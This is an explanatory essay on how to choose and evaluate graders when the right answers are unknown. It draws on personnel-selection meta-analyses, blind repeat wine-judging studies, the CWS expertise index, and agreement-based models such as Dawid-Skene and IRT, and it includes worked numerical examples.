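The сhoice of method for scoring a CV also affects how well the score predicts job performance. Under the *point method*, common in government hiring, an applicant gets a fixed number of points for each year of experience, each relevant course and so on. Schmidt and Hunter call it "credentialistic" and give it a validity of 0.11. Under the *behavioral consistency method*, the employer first asks experienced supervisors which kinds of achievement separate the best workers from the worst. Applicants describe their best achievements of those kinds, and assessors score them against a scale with sample achievements at various points. Schmidt and Hunter give this method a validity of 0.45.

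That figure is from 1998, and the 2022 ranking has no revised version of it, so it may be too high. Still, the gap between the two methods is large, given that both rely on an applicant's past. The better method takes more work because someone has to decide what good grading looks like before reading any applications.

### Correcting for range restriction

The disputed correction deals with range restriction. Only the people an employer hired have performance ratings, so a study of them can underestimate how well a test would work among *all* applicants. A standard formula for estimating the validity among applicants is

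R = rU/√(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where *r* is the correlation among those hired and *U* is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. If r is 0.25 and the applicants' scores were one and a half times as spread out, the top line is 0.25 × 1.5, or 0.375. The bottom line is √(1 + 0.0625 × 1.25), or 1.04. R is therefore 0.36. When both groups are equally spread out, U is 1 and the correlation stays as it was.

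This version assumes that the employer hired on the test alone, which almost never happens, and other versions cover other cases. Sackett and colleagues object to the values of U that researchers put into the formulas, not to the formulas themselves. Calculating U requires the applicants' scores, which usually only predictive studies have. Researchers took the average U from those studies and applied it to all the studies, including the concurrent ones.

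In a concurrent study, the employer normally hired people on some other basis before they took the test. Suppose it hired the half of applicants who scored highest in an interview. The interview scores of those hired will be much less spread out than those of all applicants, with a U of about 1.66. But if the new test correlates 0.5 with the interview, the spread of test scores shrinks by only about 8 per cent, which gives a U of 1.09. An observed correlation of 0.25 should then be corrected to 0.27. A researcher who borrows a U of 1.5 from the predictive studies would correct the same correlation to 0.36.

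Sackett's team therefore follows a "principle of conservative estimation" and makes no correction without a sound basis for estimating U. They accept that the result will probably be an underestimate, which they prefer to a large overestimate.

### The critics' case

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged this by identifying conditions in which range restriction does matter in concurrent studies. Sackett's team agreed that such conditions exist, for instance when an employer replaces one test with a very similar one. But they calculated that range restriction would matter only if the new test correlated above 0.70 with the original basis for hiring and the employer had hired no more than a tenth of its applicants. They think it implausible that the average study met both conditions.

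Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, criticize the ranking itself. Some of its validities are corrected for range restriction and others aren't, so a difference between two methods may come from the correction alone. For example, two tests might each have a validity of 0.36 among applicants. If researchers have the data to correct only the first, they will report 0.36 for it and 0.25 for the second, and the first will look clearly better even though the two are equally good. Bobko and colleagues also object to ranking interviews against cognitive ability, because an interview is a method of measurement that can itself be used to measure cognitive ability.

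Sackett's team replied in August 2025 in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, saying that most of these objections have nothing to do with conservative estimation, which is a narrow rule about when to correct. In September, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) defended the evidence for using such tests in hiring and admissions. *Hocus pocus and hydraulics functions* argues instead that employers shouldn't use corrected validities at all, because real hiring includes both measurement error and range restriction.

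Some new data indirectly support Sackett's position. Fine (2025) compared existing and applicant consumers at two large financial institutions, using the same assessment and performance measure. The applicant groups had no range restriction, yet validity didn't differ significantly between them and the existing consumers, as one would expect if restriction among the existing consumers was small. But the study covered only one assessment, and the people weren't being hired.

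The dispute matters a good deal for cognitive ability and for comparing methods with similar validities, but it matters little for years of experience. Even if researchers had missed a U of 1.5, correcting for it would raise the validity of experience from 0.07 to only 0.10.

### How much better the people hired would be

An employer who hires the highest scorers on some measure can expect their average performance to exceed that of the whole applicant pool by

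gain = validity × average score of those hired

with both the gain and the scores in standard deviations. The developer who wants twenty graders from 200 applicants would hire the top 10 per cent. On a bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a work sample with a validity of 0.33 gives a gain of 0.58. The last column below uses the same bell curves to estimate how many of the twenty hires would be among the twenty best performers in the pool:

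| Basis for hiring | Validity | Gain | Hires from the best twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.12 | 2.5 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.58 | 4.6 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.70 | 5.3 |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.74 | 5.5 |

Suppose applicants would average 75 per cent of verdicts right, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Hiring by years of experience would raise the average among those hired to about 76 per cent, hiring by a work sample to nearly 80 and hiring by a knowledge test to nearly 81. That is a useful improvement, but about three-quarters of the best graders would still be turned away.

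The gain also shrinks when an employer hires a larger share of applicants. Schmidt and Hunter report that employers usually hire between 30 and 70 per cent. At 50 per cent, the average score of those hired is only 0.80, and the gain from a work sample drops to 0.26.

Combining methods improves prediction. Sackett and colleagues calculate that six methods together, with fixed weights chosen to predict as well as possible, would reach a validity of 0.61. Without the cognitive test, validity would fall to 0.56, and hiring the top tenth of applicants would still raise average performance by almost one standard deviation. Average scores on cognitive tests differ more between Black and white applicants than scores on the other methods do, which is a reason to consider leaving these tests out. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) concludes that dropping them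 substantially reduces the disadvantage to Black applicants, generally with little or no loss of validity.

### From job ratings to grading accuracy

All these validities depend on what researchers counted as good performance, which was usually a supervisor's rating. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* notes that such ratings are widely considered the primary standard for judging selection methods. The correction for unreliable ratings removes random disagreement between supervisors, but not a mistake they share. If supervisors all overrate people who speak confidently, an interview in which confident speakers score well will appear to predict performance. Among the newly trained hospital doctors, supervisors' ratings didn't predict which doctors' patients would die.

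Overall ratings can also include helpfulness and teamwork, which have little to do with whether a grader's verdicts are right. Psychologists have traditionally held that cognitive ability predicts task performance better than it predicts these qualities. Sackett and colleagues say this needs checking in light of their revision. If it holds, a validity of 0.31 or 0.23 may understate how useful an ability test would be for choosing graders.

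Validity also varies widely around these averages. For structured interviews, it ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80 per cent of settings. Schmidt and Hunter thought that most such variation came from small samples and other statistical faults, but a good deal remains after Sackett's team allows for these. The team suggests that this is because some employers design their interviews and exercises more carefully than others, and because studies differ in what they count as performance. A cautious employer might prefer the biographical questionnaire to the interview, since its average validity is only slightly lower and its low-end results are better. Even at the ninetieth percentile, years of experience have a validity of only about 0.21, the same as a work sample at the tenth percentile.

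Few of the studies concern people who judge work for a living. Schmidt and Hunter say their conclusions apply mainly to the middle 62 per cent of American jobs by complexity, such as skilled manual and mid-level office work. Their example of a work sample is repairing faulty electric motors, where anyone can see whether the motor runs. A trial grading task is also a work sample, but the scorer must already know which grades are correct.

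A trial may also measure people at their best. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which people reach while someone watches them for a short time, from typical performance over months. Soldiers who repaired a radio in front of an observer with a checklist were probably trying hard. An applicant who grades five answers to get a job will probably try hard too, but the developer also needs to know how carefully that person will read the five-hundredth answer.

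## Blind repeat tastings by credentialed wine judges

An employer without an answer key can still check whether an applicant grades the same work the same way twice. This is hard to do with written answers because people recognise them. It is easier with wine, since someone out of sight can pour one bottle into several numbered glasses.

Robert Hodgson, who taught statistics at Humboldt State University and had judged wine himself, ran a blind repeat tasting test at the California State Fair. The judges included winemakers, sommeliers, critics, buyers, consultants and academics, according to the NZ Herald. Pucilowski (2019), the competition's chief judge for 26 years, writes in *Wine Competitions, Judgings, Medals and Scores* that they also had to pass a qualifying exam.

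### Three glasses from one bottle

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports the results of testing the competition's judges from 2005 to 2008. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year. Panels of four judges received flights (sets of wines judged together) of 30 wines, three of them from the same bottle. According to *Observations on Judging & Tasting Wines for 40+ Years* (Pucilowski, 2019), the judges knew that the competition was testing them but not how.

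About 10 per cent of the judges scored all three glasses of the same wine within one medal group. Another 10 per cent sometimes scored them anywhere from bronze to gold. Pucilowski recalls a Chardonnay that won a double gold, which requires a gold from all four judges. The same judges gave the other two glasses from that bottle average scores of silver minus and bronze plus.

Blind repeat tastings can show the upper limit of a judge's accuracy even when nobody knows the wines' true quality, because inconsistency limits accuracy. If a judge's scores for the same wines on two occasions correlate at 0.5, and the errors are random, neither set of scores can correlate with the wines' true quality above √0.5, or about 0.71.

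Hodgson found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. This may be partly because "no award" covers a wide range of scores. A judge who scores a poor wine 68, 73 and 78 gives it no award each time, but the same spread higher up the scale would span more than one medal.

He also used an analysis of variance on every panel to divide the variation in scores among its sources. The awards reflected wine quality alone in only about half of the panels. In the rest, they also reflected other factors, such as how generous a particular judge was.

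### Consistent one year, ordinary the next

An employer can select for consistency only if consistent people stay consistent. Hodgson told the NZ Herald that "those judges who were consistent one year were ordinary the next year." Pucilowski says that over eight to ten years of tests, no judge stayed in the top 15 per cent, but judges in the bottom 15 per cent tended to be there every year.

The lack of permanent leaders is weaker evidence than it seems. Even a judge good enough to have a 60 per cent chance of reaching the top 15 per cent in any one year would have less than a 2 per cent chance of doing so eight years running.

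The yearly test was also short, with four sets of three glasses for each judge. If a judge's scores for the same wine have a standard deviation of 3 points, a single year's test could easily measure it as anything from 1.6 to 4.4. If most judges are about equally consistent, luck will decide which of them rank as the most consistent each year. But a judge with a standard deviation of 6 points would look worse than 85 per cent of these judges in about nine years out of ten.

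A few erratic judges among many similar ones would therefore produce the pattern Pucilowski describes, though he gives no figures for it. If that is the explanation, an employer could use a few repeat tastings to turn away the most erratic applicants but would need many more to rank the others.

### A pass mark for judges

In *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (2009), Hodgson suggested that only judges with a weighted kappa of at least 0.7 should count as experts. Weighted kappa compares the average gap between a judge's awards for the same wine with the gap expected by chance. If the four awards (none, bronze, silver and gold) are equally likely, two random awards differ by 1.25 steps on average. A judge whose awards differ by an average of half a step therefore has a kappa of 1 − 0.5/1.25, or 0.6, which is below the threshold. At the State Fair and in a large Australian study, fewer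 than 30 per cent of the judges in each reached 0.7. That threshold is a convention, and the proportion of judges who qualify depends on it.

Hodgson and Cao (2013), in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, developed a test that accounts for lucky passes. They calculated how often a judge would pass by chance, depending on how close the awards had to be. For example, a rule might require all three glasses of a wine to get the same award or two neighbouring ones. Someone choosing among four awards at random would satisfy it 34 per cent of the time for one wine, but only 1.4 per cent of the time for four wines in a row.

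Few judges passed when Hodgson and Cao applied their test to a major competition, and many of those who failed had "vast professional experience in the wine industry." Long experience therefore doesn't guarantee consistency. But if nearly all the judges at a competition are veterans, nearly all those who fail will be veterans too. Finding out whether experience helps at all would require comparing the pass rates of veterans and newcomers.

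### Bias, discrimination and variation

A judge could pass any test of consistency by giving every wine a silver medal. Pucilowski similarly warns that judges who award only bronzes and silvers never stray far from their colleagues' scores, and he regards the habit as a sign of poor judging.

Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, examined bias, discrimination and variation separately, to find out why particular judges disagreed with the rest. Here are three imaginary judges, each of whom scores two glasses of three wines:

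| Judge's fault | Wine worth 82 | Wine worth 86 | Wine worth 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 86, 86 | 90, 90 | 94, 94 |
| Poor discrimination | 86, 86 | 86, 86 | 87, 87 |
| High variation | 77, 87 | 91, 81 | 85, 95 |

Only the judge whose scores vary widely would fail a repeat test, even though their average scores are exactly right. The organisers could correct the biased judge's scores by subtracting four points, but they could do little with scores from the judge who hardly distinguishes the wines. Some researchers therefore use an index that combines consistency with discrimination.

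Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, hid duplicate wines in large flights for 571 experts, three-quarters of them winemakers, over 15 years. Two-thirds of the experts scored red wines with statistically significant reliability, but only half did so with whites. Most achieved consistency by telling the wines apart, not by giving them all similar scores. A judge who is consistent and discriminates well may still be relying on the wrong cue.

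Gawel and Godden suggest that the experts may have used the colour of red wines as a sign of quality. Deeper colour tends to go with flavour and other good characteristics, so this could be a sensible shortcut. But a judge who relied on it would give a dark, dull wine the same high score every time, so repeat tastings would not reveal the mistake.

Competitions may also teach judges to agree more than to judge well. At the State Fair, a clerk recorded each judge's first score, and then the panel discussed the wines and judges could change their scores. Pucilowski tells judges that never changing a score is a worse fault than changing it too readily, and that he won't invite stubborn judges back. Judges find out at once whether the panel agrees with them, but they seldom find out whether they would give the same wine the same score again.

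### Better than chance, especially in groups

Judges rate the same wine more consistently than chance alone would be likely to produce. Bodington (2017), in *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates*, analysed four tastings with repeated wines. About a third of the judges came within one rank of perfect consistency and about two-thirds within two.

In *Rate the Raters* (2021), Bodington compared 54 judges who had rated 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. He reports strong positive correlations between most judges' ratings, but he couldn't distinguish about 10 per cent of the judges from people rating at random. His method assesses judges by their agreement with each other, so a perceptive judge with unusual views could also look random.

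Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, cites many studies since the 1950s in which a judge's rating of a wine varied, including Ashton's 2012 paper on experienced judges. He points to similar problems in medical diagnosis, fingerprint identification and criminal sentencing.

At the State Fair in 2019, most correlations between pairs of judges' scores were between 0.3 and 0.7. If a typical pair's scores correlate at 0.5, a standard formula implies that the average score of four judges would correlate at 0.8 with the average of another four like them. Gawel and Godden found that combining three experts' scores improved consistency for red wines, though the gain was less clear for whites.

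Averaging scores may explain why competition organisers think more highly of judges than Hodgson does. Christian Wolf, tasting director of the German competition Mundus Vini, divided his judges into eight groups by characteristics such as age, sex and profession, and gave the groups some of the same wines. Atkin, a wine critic who co-chairs a rival competition, reports that the groups' scores were usually "very close". In Wine Business International's *Does cultural background influence wine judging?*, Wolf also said that wines that won gold at his spring tasting won gold again at a second event in Copenhagen.

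Wolf and Atkin both have an interest in the reputation of wine judges, and neither reports correlations. Hodgson's comparison of American competitions, which Pucilowski summarises, found very little relation between a wine's results in one competition and another. But groups can agree closely even when their members are erratic, so Wolf's results don't contradict Hodgson's findings about individuals. If an employer assigns only one grader to each answer, the grades will reflect all of that grader's inconsistency.

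An experiment with 27 Cabernet Sauvignons from the State Fair offers more independent support for the judges. Wines Vines Analytics' *How Useful Is a Wine Expert's Opinion?* reports that 28 other experts gave quality ratings fairly similar to the judges' scores, while every wine got a high rating from some of the 174 consumers and a low one from others. Hopfer and Heymann (2014), in *Judging wine quality*, add that the experts didn't agree completely with the judges. The experts apparently share a standard that consumers don't, though that standard could be partly professional fashion.

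### Tired palates and personal taste

The judges may have been tired. Goode argues in *Do wine experts taste better or simply differently?* that blind tasting many wines in sequence is difficult even for professionals. Bodington's 2023 review lists palate fatigue and the lingering taste of the previous wine among the likely causes of error. Some judges say they are tempted to overrate a dry, acidic wine after several sweeter ones because it is refreshing. Expertise may not protect against such effects. In one experiment that Bodington cites, knowledgeable tasters were more prone than others to favour wines because they came first or last.

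The organisers eventually limited the test flights to about 12 wines and never tested judges on the first flight of the day. Even so, Pucilowski says, no judge in all those years graded the three glasses identically in every one of the four sets. Long flights can't be the whole explanation, then, although judges were still tasting about 100 wines a day. The cause matters to employers because they can shorten a tired grader's day but would have to replace a grader who is erratic even when rested.

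*Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine* (2017) tested whether consistency on repeated glasses carries over to other wines. Members of a wine economists' association tasted three glasses of one Sauvignon Blanc and three of one Pinotage, a red, along with five other wines of each variety. Most tasters who scored the repeated Sauvignon Blanc reliably also scored the other Sauvignon Blancs reliably, but the link was minimal for Pinotage. Suggested reasons include palate fatigue and the greater complexity of Pinotage. A grader's consistency on repeats of one kind of work may therefore be a poor guide to their consistency on another kind.

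Differences in personal taste are a good reason for two judges to disagree about a wine, but a poor reason for one judge to give the same wine different scores within a single flight.

### Panels trained with reference samples

Sensory scientists, who measure how food and drink taste and smell, usually ask narrower questions than whether a wine deserves a gold medal. They train a panel to rate particular attributes, using reference samples to show what each attribute tastes like and how strong it can be.

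*Basic In-Mouth Attribute Evaluation* (Mihnea, Aleixandre-Tudó and colleagues, 2018) compared a trained panel with winemakers on twelve red wines. The panel's 13 members had little experience of evaluating wine. In 15 weekly one-hour sessions, the researchers taught them to recognise and rank sweetness, sourness, bitterness, astringency and burning, using reference solutions such as fructose at 1, 4, 6 and 8 grams per litre.

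About 15 hours of training made a panel of near-beginners about as consistent and repeatable as the winemakers, and both panels measured astringency accurately. The winemakers tended to be better at telling wines apart when the differences were very small. They were more repeatable than Hodgson's results might suggest, perhaps because they were rating sourness and astringency instead of overall merit.

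Training people to a shared standard has a limit. In an experiment reported in Compusense's *Generating, refining, and calibrating targets*, two trained panels each rated the same 20 white wines three times. The panels produced very similar maps of how the wines differed, but each used the rating scales in its own way. Compusense sells software for such panels. A developer that trained two teams of graders separately might likewise find that their rankings matched but their marks differed.

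Researchers disagree about how much to screen panellists before training them. For *Chemical and Sensory Characterization of Cabernet Sauvignon Wines*, researchers in China screened 40 assessors, trained the best 12 for 90 hours, and checked each person's repeatability before the real tasting. The 12 had an average age of 22.5, so none had decades of practice. By contrast, *Novel Techniques in Sensory Characterization* draws on 30 years of training panels to argue that essentially anyone who is motivated and follows instructions can become reliable. It also cites evidence that screening makes panels worse, possibly because people lose interest during a long selection.

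*Aromatypicity of Austrian Pinot Blanc Wines* reports that 38 people attended an Austrian team's training and 12 qualified. Candidates had to get at least eight of 12 triangle tests right, which someone guessing would manage only about 2 per cent of the time. In a triangle test, two of three samples are the same and the taster must pick out the third. Because the organisers know which sample is different, the test measures accuracy as well as consistency. Here it measured whether people could detect citrus or pear in wine, which is much easier to establish than whether the wine is good.

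## Measures of expertise when the right answer is unknown

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau developed the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index for work that has no gold standard. It gives high scores only to people who score the same case consistently and different cases differently. A wine judge who gave every wine a silver medal could have passed Hodgson's repeat tastings but would get a very low CWS score. In *Decloaking the privileged expert*, Weiss and Shanteau (2012) describe "privileged experts", whose status comes from education or experience and whose judgments hardly anyone checks. They propose certifying such people for one task at a time, for a limited period, on the basis of performance.

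### The CWS index

The index is the variance between cases divided by the variance within repeats of the same case. Suppose two graders each score four answers out of 10, then score them again some weeks later:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 8, 8 | 5, 6 | 3, 2 | 9, 9 |
| Grader B | 6, 9 | 7, 4 | 5, 8 | 8, 5 |

Grader A's averages for the four answers are 8, 5.5, 2.5 and 9, and the overall average is 6.25. The squared differences from 6.25 sum to 25.25. Multiplying this by 2 (the number of scores per answer) and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of answers) gives a variance between answers of 16.8. For the variance within repeats, each pair of scores contributes half its squared difference. Two of A's pairs differ by one mark and two are identical, so the total is 1, and dividing by the four pairs gives 0.25. The index is 16.8/0.25,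 or about 67.

Grader B's averages are 7.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 6.5, so the variance between answers is 1.3. The two scores in each pair differ by three marks, so the variance within repeats is 4.5 and the index is about 0.3. A grader who scored at random would typically get an index of about 1.

The exact figure means little with so few answers. If A had scored the second answer 5 both times, the index would have doubled to about 140. Even an excellent grader would get a low index on four answers of nearly equal quality, so a developer can compare graders only if they have all scored the same set.

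### Do experts score higher?

In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), Weiss and Shanteau applied the index to data from medicine, auditing and personnel selection. The medical data came from doctors judging how likely patients were to have heart failure. The index was higher for experts than for novices. But this kind of test assumes that the researcher already knows who the experts are, as Weiss, Brennan and colleagues acknowledge in *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009). If researchers identify experts by title or years of practice, which are poor guides to accuracy, a high index for those experts is weak evidence that the index measures accuracy.

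The same problem makes a negative result hard to interpret. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in flying scenarios that involved weather. In the first of their two studies, the three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the scores. Without a record of which flights were dangerous, nobody can tell whether the index failed to detect the pilots' skill or whether flying experience doesn't make people better at this task.

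Results from training are a little more persuasive, since people presumably do improve at a new task. In simulated air traffic control, the index fell when controllers had more aircraft to handle and rose with practice. It kept rising after counts of accidents and other errors had stopped improving. Weiss and Shanteau (2007) argue that this is an advantage, because experts make too few errors to be ranked by them. A developer might have the same trouble ranking applicants with easy test answers that all of them grade correctly.

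### Tests against known answers

Weiss and colleagues' 2009 experiments avoid the circularity by using tasks with right answers. Twenty students added and multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads. Each pair stayed on screen for three to five seconds, so most students had to estimate. They did 64 problems at each of six levels of difficulty, then repeated them all in a new order. One of the best students had CWS scores between 3 and 41 on the six levels, and one of the worst had scores between 1.0 and 2.4.

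In the other experiment, twelve experienced golfers each putted 42 balls towards a target from nine places. The index used only how far the ball rolled, not where the target was or whether the ball went in the right direction.

The researchers ranked people by the index and by their average error, then correlated the two rankings. They did the same with a consensus measure, which scored people by how close they came to the group's average answer. The last column below assumes bell curves and gives the chance that each measure would pick the better of two people:

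| Task | Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Picks the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | CWS | 0.46 | 66% |
| Arithmetic | Consensus | 0.70 | 75% |
| Putting | CWS | 0.68 | 75% |
| Putting | Consensus | 0.89 | 86% |

The index was therefore modestly useful as a guide. Because the samples were so small, the margins of error are wide, from about 0.02 to 0.75 for arithmetic and 0.17 to 0.90 for putting. Even so, the arithmetic correlation of 0.46 is well above the correlations for years of experience in most hiring research.

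The shortfall in arithmetic arises partly because the index ignores consistent bias. A student whose answers are always 20 per cent too high can have an excellent CWS score. The researchers also measured accuracy by the correlation between a student's answers and the correct ones, which ignores the same kind of error. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the index. The index may therefore be more useful to a developer who needs answers ranked than to one who needs each answer passed or failed.

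In the experiments, most students' answers followed the pattern that true addition or multiplication would produce, but how closely they followed it was unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of 0.05).

### A reliable grader who rewards length

Suppose Grader A has been scoring the answers by their length. The four answers are 1,500, 1,000, 500 and 1,800 words long, and the longest contains a fatal error. If a perfect judge would have given them 4, 8, 9 and 3, A's average scores correlate at −0.96 with those scores. A's index is still 67, even though a developer would do better by reversing every ranking A makes.

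Weiss and Shanteau recognised in 2003 that someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can score highly on the index, so they regard a high score as necessary for expertise but not sufficient. They recommend measuring a response that reflects the central part of the task, and choosing one takes knowledge of the field. In the air traffic studies, for example, researchers eventually settled on the time aircraft took to cross a controller's sector.

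The concession is right, but choosing a response that matters in itself isn't enough. Time through the sector does matter in itself, so a controller who manages it well is doing at least part of the job. But a grader's score for correctness is already the response the developer cares about, and it can still depend on the answer's length. Also, if researchers choose time through the sector after seeing that it makes the index behave as expected, that behaviour is weaker evidence that the index works.

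The arithmetic and golf experiments don't resolve the objection either. Hardly anyone doing a sum or putting a golf ball would consistently aim at the wrong thing, but graders may be tempted to reward length and fluency instead of quality. The developer could test for this fault by padding some answers without changing their substance and seeing whether the scores rise, but someone would first have to suspect that length affects the scores.

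A low index is more informative than a high one if the answers differ in quality. Grader B's scores are too erratic to be of much use, whatever B is looking for. But when the answers are written, an erratic grader could still get a high index by remembering the scores they gave the first time.

### Similarity to other people's decisions

Researchers without a gold standard often make a substitute from experts' opinions. *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse* used the decisions of 33 health and social care professionals to identify which of 43 scenarios represented abuse. Researchers can also score each expert against the group's opinion.

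Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, give a proof of when this should work for yes-or-no decisions. If one grader is right with probability *p* and another with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

since they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with a colleague who is right 80 per cent of the time on 74 per cent of cases. Someone who is right only 60 per cent of the time will agree with that colleague on 56 per cent. More accurate people therefore agree more with others, as long as the others are right more than half the time. If the colleague were right only 40 per cent of the time, the better grader would agree with them less often (42 per cent, compared with 48).

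Kurvers and colleagues checked the prediction in four sets of data with known outcomes. For each person, they calculated the average percentage of decisions shared with each of the others, and correlated it with accuracy:

| Task | People | Cases | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Melanoma in images of the skin | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
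| Political and economic forecasts | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These correlations are high for a measure that uses no answer key, though the one for mammograms is clearly lower. Twenty to thirty decisions per person were usually enough to identify people who then did well on other cases. The best performers were more alike than the worst, who were bad in many different ways.

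Identifying experts by their similarity to others worked only on cases where the majority was right. On the rest, it did not pick out the people who found the correct answer, so it may miss the skill that distinguishes an elite grader. Choosing by closeness to the panel's average could likewise have missed the best of Goldberg's psychologists.

Raw agreement is also misleading when flaws are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are flawed, and a typical grader flags 6 of those and passes 80 of the 90 sound ones. Someone who passes every answer without reading it will agree with the typical grader on 84 answers. A much better grader, who flags 9 of the flawed answers and passes 85 of the sound ones, will agree on only about 82 if their errors are independent. The proof doesn't cover this case because it uses a single accuracy figure for each person, as Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge. This problem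 may be one reason for the weaker result in mammography, where only 27 of the 155 women had cancer.

Kappa solves this problem because it corrects for chance agreement, so a rater who passes everything scores zero. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing of Automated Neonatal Seizure* (2025) compared several ways of telling expert from non-expert raters of seizures in newborn babies. A test based on average kappa did best, with a weighted accuracy of 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.66 for classifying every rater as an expert. The test compared raters with a group of known experts, which a developer may not have.

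### Estimating each grader's accuracy

Agreement can also yield an estimate of how often each person is right. Take three graders who are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. By the formula above, the first two agree on 74 per cent of answers, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first grader, one then calculates

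√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

and converts it back by adding 1 and halving, which gives 90 per cent. The developer has recovered the grader's accuracy from nothing but the agreement rates.

*Consensus theory* estimates each rater's competence from the pattern of agreement among raters and gives more competent raters more weight when deciding the answers. Weller and Mann (1997), in *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory*, tried it on elbow X-rays and compared the estimates with follow-up results. The model assumes that each rater's sensitivity equals their specificity, which is rarely true in practice. In 1,200 simulated data sets, breaking that assumption did little harm when the raters were highly competent.

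In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates a separate rate for each kind of error a grader makes. A computer starts with provisional verdicts on which answers are flawed, such as the majority's, and estimates each grader's sensitivity and specificity against them. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is flawed, then re-estimates the rates, and repeats the two steps until the figures barely change.

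For example, suppose that 20 per cent of answers are flawed. One grader, with an estimated sensitivity of 80 per cent and specificity of 95 per cent, flags an answer. Two others, each with an estimated sensitivity of 60 per cent and specificity of 70 per cent, pass it. The probability that an answer is flawed and receives these verdicts is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.0256. The probability that it is sound and receives them is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.0196. The probability that this answer is flawed is therefore 0.0256/(0.0256 + 0.0196), or 57 per cent, although two of the three graders passed it.

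*Item response models*, which come from educational testing, do a similar job for scores on a scale. They treat each score as the result of a hidden true level, random error, and the cut-offs at which a particular expert moves from one score to the next. The models give less weight to experts with large random errors, but not to those with unusual cut-offs, because they can adjust for severity or generosity.

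Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, tested six such models on data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which more than 3,000 experts rate countries' political institutions. The ratings they used measured how free citizens were from political killings, on a scale from 1 to 5. Most experts rate one or two countries, so a generous expert on one country and a severe expert on another could make the two look more different than they are. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate extra countries, so that the models can compare overlapping ratings.

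In simulations, the models recovered the true levels better than simple averages did when experts varied in reliability and in their use of the scale, and about as well when they didn't. But Marquardt and Pemstein took the average expert rating as the "true" level and then added errors to it. The simulations therefore show that the models can remove certain errors, but they don't show whether V-Dem's experts are right about political killings.

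### When two graders share an error

All these agreement measures rely on most raters doing better than chance. Three graders who are right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time agree exactly as often as three who are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, so agreement alone can't distinguish them. It is usually safe to assume that qualified people do better than chance.

The measures also assume that errors are largely independent, apart from the effect of case difficulty, which is a much less safe assumption. Suppose Xenia judges 90 of 100 answers correctly, while Yusuf and Zoe each judge 70 correctly. If all their errors are independent, Yusuf and Zoe will both misjudge about 9 of the answers, and the calculation for three graders will give the correct accuracies.

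Now suppose that fluent prose misleads Yusuf and Zoe about the same 30 answers. They agree with each other on all 100 answers, and each agrees with Xenia on 66. The calculation puts Yusuf and Zoe at 100 per cent and Xenia at 66, so the developer would dismiss Xenia, the best grader. A majority vote would also get those 30 answers wrong.

Far less overlap than this would distort the estimates. If Yusuf and Zoe are both wrong on 13 answers instead of 9, they agree on 66 of the 100 instead of 58. The calculation then gives all three graders an estimated accuracy of 78 per cent, which hides Xenia's advantage.

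In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), ten experts voted on pairs of material structures, and a vote counted as an error if it went against a computed score. Of the 45 possible pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than they would have if their errors were independent, by an average of about 8 percentage points. Hard cases alone can produce this pattern because everyone tends to get them wrong, so the researchers compared votes only within groups of similar measured difficulty. They concluded that the experts shared a criterion that the score lacked. That criterion could be valid, which would mean the score was at fault, but a shared prejudice would produce the same pattern of agreement.

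High agreement with a panel is ambiguous for the same reason. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), two AI judges agreed with the experts more closely (average kappas of 0.59 and 0.55) than the experts agreed with one another (0.48). A judge more accurate than the experts would produce that result. For example, a perfect judge would agree with an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time on 80 per cent of cases, while two such experts with independent errors would agree on only 68 per cent. A judge that had picked up the panel's habits would also agree closely with the experts. The study describes the result as alignment with a noisy panel, not as superiority.

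Marquardt and Pemstein warn that experts who make similar errors will reliably agree with each other. They recommend choosing experts who are unlikely to be biased or whose biases differ, but say this is hard to do and hard to check. Their warning at least gives developers a reason not to recruit every grader from the same laboratory or train them all with the same examples.

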